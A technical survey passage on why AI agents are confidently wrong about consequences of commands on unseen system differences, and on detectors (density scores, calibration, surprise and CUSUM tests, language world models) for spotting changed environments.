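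One might hope that better models will solve all this. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that they won't, because density depends on the coordinates in which one describes the data. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates, then in one dimension

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. The density is 0.5 at $x = 0.25$ and 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, so the first point looks more unusual. We can describe the same data by $z = x^4$ without losing information. The density of $z$ is $2x/4x^3 = 1/(2x^2)$, which is 8 at the first point and about 0.9 at the second. The second point now looks more unusual, although we know both densities exactly. Le Lan and Dinh show that one can choose coordinates to produce any ranking, or to make the density the same everywhere.

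Their argument is about continuous data, so it applies to embeddings but not directly to tokens, which have probabilities rather than densities. If the mean and covariance are refitted, the Mahalanobis distance stays the same under linear changes of coordinates, but not under the non-linear changes that a neural network makes from layer to layer. The choice of layer can therefore affect which transcripts look strange.

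Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a more general objection. What an operator wants to know is how probable it is that a text comes from a changed system. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{changed} \mid x)}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{changed})}{p(x \mid \text{ordinary})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{changed})}{P(\text{ordinary})}$$

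A density score estimates only $p(x \mid \text{ordinary})$. In an example from the paper, ordinary data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and foreign data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The points 2 and −2 have the same density under the ordinary distribution, so a density score treats them alike. But 2 is about seven times as likely under the foreign distribution as under the ordinary one, and −2 is about 400 times less likely. Here, a deliberately wrong model of the ordinary data, with its mean far below zero, detects foreign data better than the correct model does. Similarly, when Li and colleagues modelled the features of photographs, their density model became better at detecting foreign photographs as they made it fit the ordinary ones less well.

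The same paper criticises distances between learned features. A network learns the features its task requires, which may not include those that would reveal an unfamiliar input. The researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs. An embedding of an agent's transcript could similarly lose a version number if version numbers seldom mattered in training.

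Scores from a classifier's logits (its outputs before conversion to probabilities) have a different problem. They measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known label to choose. A photograph of two known objects can raise that uncertainty even though it isn't foreign, and a foreign input can resemble one known class so strongly that the uncertainty stays low. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another and was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two foreign datasets.

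Larger models reduce these errors but don't remove them. For a very large vision model trained on internet-scale data, Li and colleagues estimate that more than 5% of error on a hard test still comes from foreign images whose features look like those of ordinary images. Feng and colleagues are more optimistic about text, since their combined monitors improved steadily with model size. But in their tests with the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, every method caught less than 20% of the conversations about tools. The two papers are compatible, because a score can be worth adding to a monitor even if it is a poor estimate of whether something has changed.

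### What the proposed repairs can mend

Likelihood ratios are meant to remove the influence of the background. Ren and colleagues trained a second model on corrupted copies of the data, typically with 10 to 20% of the characters or pixels replaced at random. This destroys the meaningful patterns and leaves general statistics, such as the share of black pixels. The score is then the difference

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

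where $\theta$ is the ordinary model and $\theta_0$ the background model. Whatever both models predict equally well cancels out. The AUROC improved in all three of their tests:

| Familiar data | Foreign data | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA of known bacteria | DNA of bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

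An operator could do something similar with a model fine-tuned on reference transcripts and a general language model as the background. Random identifiers are about equally unlikely under both models, so they would no longer dominate the score. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out that the method depends on both models capturing the background equally well. The correction can also make detection worse. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that, in detectors of AI-written text, absolute perplexity wrongly singled out informal human writing with an AUROC of 0.78. A ratio lowered this to 0.51, about chance, but made the detector worse at recognising text from other AI models.

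Typicality tests deal with inputs that look too likely. They compare the average log-density of $N$ inputs with its expected value, which is minus the entropy $H$ of the distribution, and accept the inputs only if the two are close:

$$\left| H(p) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n) \right| \le \epsilon$$

The house numbers would fail such a test because their likelihood is too high, and so might a transcript in which one error message repeats for pages. But the test still uses an average, so in the 400-token example a shift from 0.60 to 0.62 is too small to matter in either direction. For embeddings, the result also depends on the coordinates, and Le Lan and Dinh construct coordinates in which every set of inputs passes. Li and colleagues add that different notions of typicality can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

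Feature distances make the score less dependent on exact wording. To improve their distance score, Ren and colleagues (2022) subtracted the distance to a second normal distribution, fitted to a broad sample of web text. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424, this relative distance reached 0.958 for the model's summaries and 0.828 for the articles. On the legal texts, it did worse than the plain distance for the translations, with an AUROC of 0.355. The correction also can't supply a feature the network never learned.

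The remaining repairs address dilution. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging hides the tokens that matter most in long texts, so their replacement, LongPPL, uses far fewer tokens. Hofmann and colleagues replace the plain average of embeddings with a weighted average learned from familiar texts. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar news articles, the share of unfamiliar texts wrongly accepted fell from 27.84% for the best earlier method to 4.67%. In translation, it fell only from 77.08% to 70.37%.

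It is hard to know in advance which tokens in an agent's observations matter. Scoring each observation by its single most surprising token would avoid dilution completely, but then any random identifier could set off an alarm.

None of these repairs helps with an outcome shift that is absent from the text. The history before the deletion is the same on machines A and B, so each method gives both the same score. A likelihood ratio subtracts the same two numbers, a typicality test compares the same average with the same entropy, and a feature distance starts from the same vector.

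## Why agents are confident about consequences they have not checked

A novelty score rates the text that an agent has read. An operator could instead ask the model to predict whether `customers.csv` and `orders.csv` will still be in `data` after the agent runs `rm -rf backup/*`. The files will remain on machine A, where `backup` is a copy, but not on machine B, where `backup` is a link to `data`. A good model predicts with the same high confidence that they will remain on both machines, and it can do so without any error in reasoning.

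### An average over possible systems

Pretraining data contain records of work on a great many computers. Facts about each computer determined what its commands did, but the records often leave those facts out. To predict the next observation $o$ well across all these records, a model has to allow for every system $m$ that could have produced the history $h$:

$$p(o \mid h, a) = \sum_m p(o \mid m, h, a)\,p(m \mid h)$$

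The model's prediction for action $a$ is an average of the predictions for each possible system, weighted by how probable that system is given the history. Suppose 1% of directories that look like `backup` are links. After the deletion, a listing of `data` shows the files if `backup` is a copy, but not if it is a link. The predicted probability that the files survive is therefore $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$. The history is the same on A and B, so the model assigns 99% on both.

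Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive distribution. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the best possible sequence model for a given body of pretraining data approximates it. During training, the model learns a rule from inputs to outputs that gives roughly the same answers as Bayes' rule, without carrying out Bayes' rule step by step when it runs. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) made an earlier version of this argument, showing that a model can infer an unstated concept from examples in a prompt when its pretraining data come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with hidden states. Real text is messier and real models fall short of the best possible one, so the formula describes an ideal, and it is unknown how closely real models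 approach it.

The 99% is correct only for an agent that hasn't checked, because evidence in the history changes the weights. If the agent has already run `ls -l`, the output shows whether `backup` is a link, and all the weight goes to systems that match the output.

### When a command counts as evidence

The weights in the formula depend on the history before the action. A model trained on records of other people's work may in effect use $p(m \mid h, a)$ instead, and so treat the command as evidence about the system. This can make it even more confident, because people often know things about their machines that the records don't show. For example, an administrator who created a link last week is unlikely to delete files through it, so the model may treat a delete command as evidence that there is no link.

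Suppose that administrators run the deletion in half of the cases where `backup` is a copy, and in 1% of the cases where it is a link. Among the records that contain the command, the share of links is then

$$p(\text{link} \mid h, a) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5} \approx 0.0002$$

The files survive in 99.98% of these records. That figure is correct when an administrator who knows the machine types the command, but for an agent that has seen only the output of `ls`, the chance of a link is still 1%.

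*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls mistakes of this kind self-delusions. It argues that a model should condition on observations as usual but treat its own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about hidden facts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives an extreme example. An expert trader with private information buys before every rise in a stock and sells before every fall, so every trade makes a profit. A model trained on records of these trades, without the private information, can't tell whether the stock is about to rise or fall. But every trade in its data made a profit, so it predicts a profit whether it buys or sells.

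This bias disappears if whoever chose the recorded actions knew only what the history contains, because their choices then carry no extra information about the system. Records of agents' own runs meet this condition. Developers train current agents on both records that meet it and records that don't, so it isn't clear how much of the bias remains.

### What calibration guarantees

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 99% probability happen 99% of the time. The model in the example is calibrated, because across 10,000 machines with this history, the files survive the deletion on 9,900 and vanish on 100. But its forecast is the same for every machine, so it can't help anyone find the 100. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler case, in which a model gives every option on a balanced multiple-choice test the same probability.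 That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the correct answers.

Calibration also depends on the mix of systems the agent works on. If a company replaces all its backup copies with links, the 99% forecast is wrong on all of its machines.

A single probability also doesn't show where the risk comes from. For example, in one group of machines, 1% might have a link instead of a copy, and the deletion always destroys the live files on those machines. In a second group, every machine has a copy, but a random fault destroys the live files in one deletion out of 100. The correct forecast is a 99% chance that the live files survive in both groups, but looking at the directory first helps only in the first group.

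*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) proposes telling such cases apart by training a model to predict pairs of results for the same input. Here a pair would be two deletions on one machine, with the files restored in between. The chance of losing the files both times is 1% in the group with links and $0.01^2$, or 0.01%, in the group with random faults. A model that sees the first result before it predicts the second has to learn this difference. After one loss, it should predict another with certainty in the group with links and with a probability of 1% in the group with random faults.

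The paper shows that calibration on pairs is equivalent to what it calls second-order calibration, in which the model also correctly reports how much the true probabilities vary among inputs it can't distinguish. Single results don't generally reveal this variation without further assumptions. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) points out that a model that reports such a spread can still get it wrong. For example, a model might give two groups of machines the same 1% average risk but different spreads. If the true risks are 0.5% and 1.5%, the model can be calibrated over both groups together but wrong about each.

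An operator could collect pairs on disposable copies of machines, but hardly in production. The model's output could then indicate that the risk depends on a hidden fact, but still not whether the model is working on A or B.

### Which command to write and what it will do

A model can also be confident about which command to write without knowing much about its effect. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, separate the two. They add up the uncertainty $U$ of a whole run as

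$$U(\text{run}) = U(\text{task}) + \sum_i \big[\,U(\text{action}_i) + U(\text{observation}_i)\,\big]$$

where each action depends on what came before it, and each observation depends on the action and the state of the system. The probabilities that a model assigns to its own tokens measure only the uncertainty about the action. After a request to free disk space, `rm -rf backup/*` may be by far the most probable command, whatever it would do on this machine.

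A model can also be uncertain about which command to write when the choice doesn't affect the outcome. `rm -rf backup/*` and `rm -fr backup/*` differ only in the order of their option letters and do the same thing. A model that gives each a probability of 50% has one bit of uncertainty about the action but none about which is safer. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem, because high uncertainty at a step can come from a lack of knowledge or from a choice between several good commands.

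They also tested how well common measures of confidence predict failure on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests by talking to a simulated customer and calling tools. Two models each attempted 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks once. They averaged three measures over each run: the negative log-probability of the agent's tokens, the entropy over the five most probable tokens, and the agent's stated probability that its current action was correct. AUROC here shows how well each measure ranks failed runs as less certain than successful ones.

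| Agent and domain | Tasks solved | AUROC, token likelihood | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The values run from about 0.47, no better than chance, to 0.69. The last row is very weak evidence because it rests on only about four failed runs. GPT-4.1's results on telecom tasks are statistically significant for all three measures, so there is some signal, but it is too weak to use for deciding when an agent may delete something. Runs also fail for many reasons other than a wrong assumption about the system, and these figures don't separate failures by cause.

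Oh and colleagues tried to estimate uncertainty about observations from the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to incoming customers' messages. Another language model had written these messages, so the researchers knew the true probabilities. The agent's probabilities differed markedly from the true ones. In many cases, a separate model came closer than the agent's model when prompted to act as an impartial observer and predict what the agent would receive next. The comparison covers only customers' messages, and tool output could be easier or harder to predict.

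### Stated confidence and a step count

Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated confidence with a baseline forecast that uses only the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, they allowed two open-weight models up to 50 steps per task and asked at every step how likely the agent was to succeed. For Qwen3.5-9B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.533, compared with 0.755 for the step count. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.293 and 0.768, so this agent tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed. The step count does well because failing runs continue towards the 50-step limit.

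The ranking reversed when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered HotpotQA questions by looking up articles: its stated confidence identified successful runs better than the step count did. But these runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step count predicted success no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). Gemini's forecasts of success were also too high at every step.

ALFWorld has a built-in expert planner that shows how far each state is from the goal. Lin and colleagues counted a step as an error if it increased that distance. At the first error of a run, the two models stated an average confidence of 86% and 84% in the action they were taking. The first error came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and at most one in ten of the runs with an error succeeded.

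The same experiment includes a real example of a forecast that was well calibrated but uninformative. Lin and colleagues corrected Llama's forecasts with isotonic regression, which adjusts stated probabilities to match observed success rates but never reverses their order. The calibration error fell from 0.650 to below 0.001, but AUROC was 0.498, about the same as chance. Because the original order was worse than chance, the correction gave practically every forecast the same value, 11%. Although 32% of runs succeeded, the 11% figure counts each run once per step, which gives more weight to the long, failing runs. An operator who looked only at the calibration error would have ranked this forecast above the step count.

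### Familiar wording and internal signs of truth

A model's internal activations might reveal more than the confidence it states. Researchers can train small classifiers on these activations to separate true statements from false ones, often with high accuracy. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how much this accuracy depends on wording. They took statements known to be true or false and added typos or stray punctuation, or rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then measured how well true and false statements could still be separated in ten models as the text became less predictable to the model (higher perplexity).

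With Llama 3.1 8B, two such classifiers and a direct question to the model each reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording. All three got worse as the wording became less familiar. Haller and colleagues both trained and tested the classifiers on altered statements, so the decline doesn't come only from moving a classifier to a new kind of text. The decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly.

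In these tests, the internal signal was clearest when the wording was familiar, which makes it a doubtful safeguard on machine B. "Deleting a backup leaves the original intact" is a familiar sentence and generally true, so a classifier would presumably mark it as true on both machines. However, Haller and colleagues tested general facts, not statements about a particular system. Familiarity also doesn't explain all their results. Translation into French or Spanish weakened the signal without measurably raising perplexity, and topics with more familiar wording weren't reliably more robust.

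### How much a failure should change a prediction

So far the agent has had no evidence that distinguishes one system from another. When it gets evidence, Bayes' rule determines how far its prediction should move. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text game in which the correct answer is known exactly. The player must open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. If the rule has changed, only the hammer works. Every failed attempt prints the same word, "nothing".

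A failure of the key is certain under the changed rule and has a 20% chance under the normal one. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of a changed rule by $1/0.2 = 5$. If 5% of chests follow the changed rule, the numbers are:

| Failures of the key | Odds of a changed rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| 2 | 25 to 19 | 57% |
| 3 | 125 to 19 | 87% |

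If $\pi$ is the probability that the rule has changed, then with one attempt left the hammer wins with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$. The hammer is therefore better once $\pi$ exceeds $0.8/1.8$, or about 44%. An ideal player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with the probabilities above. The models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, nearly the same as the ideal. They were imitating a player whose probabilities had already been calculated, so the result doesn't show that they would have worked them out themselves. But they learned to respond correctly to each further failure, and to switch sooner for rules that changed more often.

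Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models only for winning. After this training, they assigned the hammer a probability of 10% following one failure and 77% following two. They played better, but their probabilities no longer matched the odds. Developers train many agents with rewards for success, so the probability an agent assigns to an outcome of its own command may be more extreme than the evidence justifies, even if the pretrained model was well calibrated.

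Training had the opposite effect when switching was rare in the original games. When the player switched in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. Training also reduced the small probability the models gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Reinforcement learning strengthens only actions that the model tries successfully, and these models hardly ever tried the hammer at the right time. With four or eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. An agent that trains almost entirely on ordinary systems might similarly become more persistent with familiar commands, though nobody has shown this outside the game.

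Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, a model with ordinary pretraining that couldn't play whole games reliably enough for the full experiment. After one failure, the model switched tools 95% of the time when its initial preference for the usual tool was weak, and 74% of the time when that preference was strong.

An agent can learn which system it is on only from a result that is more likely on one system than on the other. `rm -rf backup/*` prints nothing whether `backup` is an ordinary directory or a link to the live files, so the empty output is no evidence either way. If the agent put the odds of a link at 1 to 99 before running the command, the output gives it no reason to change them, even when the command has deleted the live files.

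### Agents that rely on what they learned in pretraining

An agent's prior is what it expects before seeing evidence about the case at hand, and it comes mostly from pretraining. *EvoBelief* compares an agent that forms and tests rules about its surroundings with one that uses the same language model but never lets a learned rule guide its predictions or plans. In one ALFWorld task, both agents stood at a countertop and had to cool a mug, with the fridge across the kitchen. The agent that did not use learned rules predicted that the command to cool the mug with the fridge would work from there. The command returned "Nothing happens", and the agent did not recover before reaching its limit of 50 decisions. The other agent had learned from earlier tasks with bread and lettuce that it had to stand at the open fridge, so it walked there first and finished in 10 decisions.

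The differences were larger in the test with the locked door, where the right key changed after episode 20. Two of the three versions also had unexpected preconditions, such as a box that the agent could lift only with the door shut. On these two, the agent without learned rules solved at most 2% of episodes, both before and after the change. On the milder third version, it solved 48% before and 50% after. The change of key therefore explains little of its failure, and the unexpected preconditions probably explain most of it. The agent that tested rules solved 62% to 95% of episodes across the three versions. Without its experiments, it did no better than the agent without learned rules.

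Agents can remain confident about consequences they haven't checked even when they are trained in the environment. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a science simulation that had to turn on a red light bulb. The instructions told it to focus on the bulb first, but there was no red bulb in the room. The agent kept trying to focus on it and failing as training went on, when it should have searched the other rooms. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to the model exploring too little beyond the behaviour it is most confident in.

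### The case for strong priors

Strong priors are usually right, and an agent without them would perform badly. In the chest game, if the key has failed once and one attempt remains, trying the key again wins 63% of the time and trying the hammer wins 21%. An agent that abandoned its prior after one failure would therefore lose more often. Similarly, a failed API call can come from a typo or a brief network fault as well as from a new version of the API.

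Priors also let an agent avoid harmful experiments. An agent can learn from pretraining text that `rm` deletes files without moving them to a recycle bin, whereas finding this out by experiment would destroy files. The agents in *EvoBelief* could experiment freely because a failed attempt in a simulation wastes only a few steps. The paper acknowledges that experiments on real systems can be expensive or irreversible, and suggests explicit risk limits or human approval for them.

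How much an agent must learn beyond its pretrained expectations depends on the environment. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where those expectations mostly hold, the agent without learned rules or a memory of earlier tasks solved 43% to 53% of the tasks. Testing rules raised this to between 64% and 76%. This gain was large for environments where pretrained expectations were supposed to be good, but it came from trials that were easy to run and whose failures were visible.

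If the agent has only run `ls`, 99% is a sensible estimate for the deletion. Whether to act on it also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and therefore on how useful a check would be. An operator who knows something about the local systems can improve the estimate without any trial. For example, a line in the agent's standing instructions such as "our backup directories are often links to live data" becomes part of the history and shifts the weights towards systems like machine B.

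## Comparing predicted results with actual results

After an agent runs a command, a detector can compare the result with what the agent expected. In the locked-door test from *EvoBelief*, for example, the blue key's failure was the first sign that a different key now opened the door. A detector can use such failures without knowing in advance what kind of change to look for. It needs a prediction for each action and a running record of how far the results differ from the predictions.

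### From prediction to surprise

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the action, a predictor assigns a probability to every possible observation, given the history and the chosen action.
2. The agent acts and receives the observation $o_{t+1}$.
3. The detector computes the surprise, the negative log-probability of that observation.
4. The detector adds any excess over the normal level of surprise to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

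If $q$ is the predictor, the surprise is

$$u_{t+1} = -\log q(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The predictor is a world model, which predicts the next observation or state from the history and an action. An observation with a predicted probability of one half has a surprise of 0.7 nats, and one with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of 6.9 nats.

Surprise and the likelihood score for a whole transcript both use the same token probabilities, but surprise covers one observation at a time, so a long history can't dilute it. Surprise also depends on the command. `Permission denied` is a familiar phrase, but it is a surprising reply to a write that worked a minute ago. An empty output also has a surprise value, because the predictor can give a probability that the output ends before its first token.

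Some output, such as a build log full of random identifiers, is hard to predict on any machine, so the detector has to compare each result with what is normal for that kind of command.

### Adding up small surprises

A single result seldom settles whether a system has changed. The CUSUM test (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954, combines the evidence from many results:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + u_t - \mu - k)$$

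Here $\mu$ is the average surprise on ordinary systems and $k$ is an allowance for small excesses. The test raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Because $S_t$ never falls below zero, a long uneventful period can't delay a later alarm.

Suppose the average surprise is 2 nats on an ordinary system and 3 nats on a changed one, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4. Before the change, each action lowers the total by 0.5 on average, so it stays near zero. After the change, each action raises it by 0.5, and the alarm comes after about eight actions. In this example, the system changes after the third action:

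| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

None of these results would stand out by itself. If surprise is normally distributed and independent between results, with a standard deviation of 1 nat, a standard approximation shows that CUSUM with a threshold of 4 detects the change after about 8 actions on average and raises a false alarm about once every 340 actions. A test that judged each result separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 25 actions to detect the change. Doubling the CUSUM threshold to 8 raises the average delay to about 16 actions but reduces false alarms to about one every 19,000 actions.

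The test detects changes that make results harder to predict, but some changes make them easier to predict. Suppose an API normally rejects 10% of requests, and the predictor assigns rejection a 10% probability. The average surprise is about 0.33 nats. If the API starts to accept every request and discard the data, every reply is the one predicted with 90% probability, and the average surprise falls to 0.11 nats. The CUSUM total stays at zero, although the API has stopped working. A second CUSUM for unusually low surprise could detect this change, but it would also cause more false alarms.

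### Detectors for games and simulated robots

Most evidence for this approach comes from agents that learn by trial and error in games and physics simulations. Danesh and Fern's 2021 detector uses several models to predict each feature of the next observation and runs a separate CUSUM test on each feature's prediction error. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that Danesh and Fern tested it only by adding noise to the observations. Such noise changes what the agent sees but not what its actions do.

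Haider and colleagues built a detector for changes in the dynamics themselves. It uses five neural networks, each trained to predict the next state as a probability distribution. For every action, the detector draws 200 samples from each network and compares all 1,000 with the actual next state. It raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold set using data from the unchanged system. In one example, an extra force starts pushing a simulated robot arm after 50 steps, and the error of most samples rises immediately.

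A threshold that suits one environment may not suit another. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, therefore proposed a test with no threshold to set. They used DreamerV2, a world model that learns from images. It summarises the history as $h_t$ and describes the current situation with a compact code $z_t$. It can estimate this code from the history alone, or from the history together with the new image $x_t$. With $h_0$ for an empty history, the detector raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

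$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big] \le \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)\big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. The left side measures a form of surprise, which is how much the new image changes the estimate based on the history. The right side measures how much the image helps when the model has no history.

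On a familiar system, a well-trained model predicts the next situation from the history, so the left side is small, perhaps 0.2. The model's estimate from the image alone is also close to its full estimate, so the right side might be $5 - 1 = 4$. After a change, the history leads to a wrong prediction and the model may interpret the image poorly. The left side might then rise to 6 and the right side fall to $5 - 4 = 1$. If the image alone gives a worse estimate than no information, the right side is negative and the alarm is certain. Training makes this pattern likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the evidence for the test comes from experiments.

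Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in ordinary versions of games and robot simulations, then moved them to altered versions. The false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every environment. Danesh and Fern's detector averaged 31% in Atari games and 28% in the robot simulations, although it reacted faster to several of the changes to robots. The delay and accuracy of the new test varied widely:

| Change | Average delay in steps | AUROC |
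|---|---|---|
| Cars in the game Freeway become invisible | at most 0.01 | at least 0.99 |
| Actions in a grid game are flipped | at most 0.01 | 0.991 |
| Floors in the game Kangaroo are swapped | 9.9 | 0.787 |
| A boxer has only one arm | 52.6 | 0.708 |
| A four-legged robot's joints have more damping | 112.9 | 0.507 |

The flipped actions show that prediction can detect changed dynamics almost immediately when every move has a visibly different result. With the stiffer joints, however, the test did no better than chance. The delays start at the first step where the change could be observed, so they exclude any time before it had a visible effect.

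The same paper shows how ordinary situations can cause false alarms. An agent that always walked through a door from left to right had never learned what the door looked like from behind, so the detector flagged that view as a change. Detection accuracy was 0.49 in this test and rose to 0.91 when the agent had trained on both sides of the door. A computer agent's predictor could similarly flag a normal but rare reply, such as the message a server shows during its yearly maintenance.

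Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, ran a CUSUM test on the prediction error of DreamerV3, the next version of the same world model, while the model controlled a simulated walking robot. The test standardises each error using the mean and standard deviation of the last 100 or so values, then applies an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 8. When Yang doubled gravity, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later in three runs, with no earlier false alarm. The test received one value every 100 frames, so it detected the change after about 2 to 10 values.

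The moving baseline prevents false alarms while the agent is still learning and its errors drift. But it would also adjust to a slow change in the system and so hide it, and Yang left gradual changes to future work. Yang first tried measuring surprise separately on each new step, but found it too weak and noisy, so the test uses the model's training loss instead. Computer agents may have the same problem, since they may take only a few relevant actions on a system.

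These detectors also have an advantage that a computer agent often lacks, because their world models learned what was normal through long training in the unchanged environment (150,000 frames in Yang's case). An agent on an unfamiliar server has to judge what is normal from its pretraining or from records that the operator supplies.

### Predicting what a computer will print

For text, the predictor can be a language world model, which is a language model that reads the history and an action, then writes what the system would return. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two such models, trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, software tools, search engines and graphical interfaces. The team built them to simulate training environments for other agents and didn't test whether they can detect changed systems.

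Such a model can predict unusual output when the session history makes it likely. In one example, a command fetched data from a local server and passed it to a program that formats JSON. The model inferred that Node.js was missing, so the server had never started. It therefore predicted that the fetch would fail silently and the formatter would report a particular error about empty input.

The team had another language model compare the predictions with the real observations. This judge gave marks for format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism and completeness, which the team converted to a score out of 100. The results of calculations had to match exactly, as did the contents of files the agent had written earlier in the session. A plausible answer was enough for timestamps, process numbers and facts about the machine that predated the session, because the predicting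 model had no way to determine them.

This scoring is fair to the model but lenient for finding hidden differences. Whether `backup` is a copy of `data` or a link to it was settled before the session began, so a prediction that `ls -l` would show an ordinary directory on machine B, where `backup` is a link, could still earn full marks.

The team also wrote automatic checks for whether predictions took account of earlier changes, such as a file that the agent had edited or a record it had added to a database. The table shows the scores for terminals and tools, followed by the share of these checks that each model passed:

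| Model | Terminal score | Tool score | Earlier changes, terminal | Earlier changes, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 69.9 | 56.1% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 70.1 | 53.7% | 88.0% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.7 | 68.2 | 51.2% | 78.0% |

The last two columns are easier to interpret than the scores out of 100, which aren't percentages of correct predictions. In terminals, even the best of these models failed more than 40% of the checks. A detector based on that model would therefore often find mismatches caused by the model's errors, even when the system hadn't changed.

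Agents sometimes state a prediction in their reasoning before they act. *Qwen-AgentWorld* compared such predictions with the real results on terminal tasks and found that 69.9% were correct before world-model training and 78.3% after it. At the latter error rate of about 22%, an agent that made ten independent predictions on an ordinary system would have a 91% chance of at least one mismatch. Raising an alarm at every mismatch would therefore be useless, but a running count of mismatches could still detect a system on which the error rate had risen to 50%.

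Records from the operator's own systems can improve the predictions. Long and colleagues built Trace2Env, a simulator that turns past sessions into a reference book of commands, observed results and rules. A language model looks up relevant entries before each prediction and keeps a separate record of what has changed in the current session. With 20 recorded sessions, this raised GPT-5.6's score on terminals from 55.8 to 65.4. The score was still rising at 36 sessions, the largest number tested.

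An operator shouldn't choose a predictor by how well it performs tasks as an agent. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict observations in ALFWorld, one on the real next observations and the other on observations from unrelated steps. The version trained on unrelated observations predicted correctly only 27% of the time, compared with 46% before training and 57% for the version trained on real ones. But it completed 35% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 11% before training and 37% for the other version.

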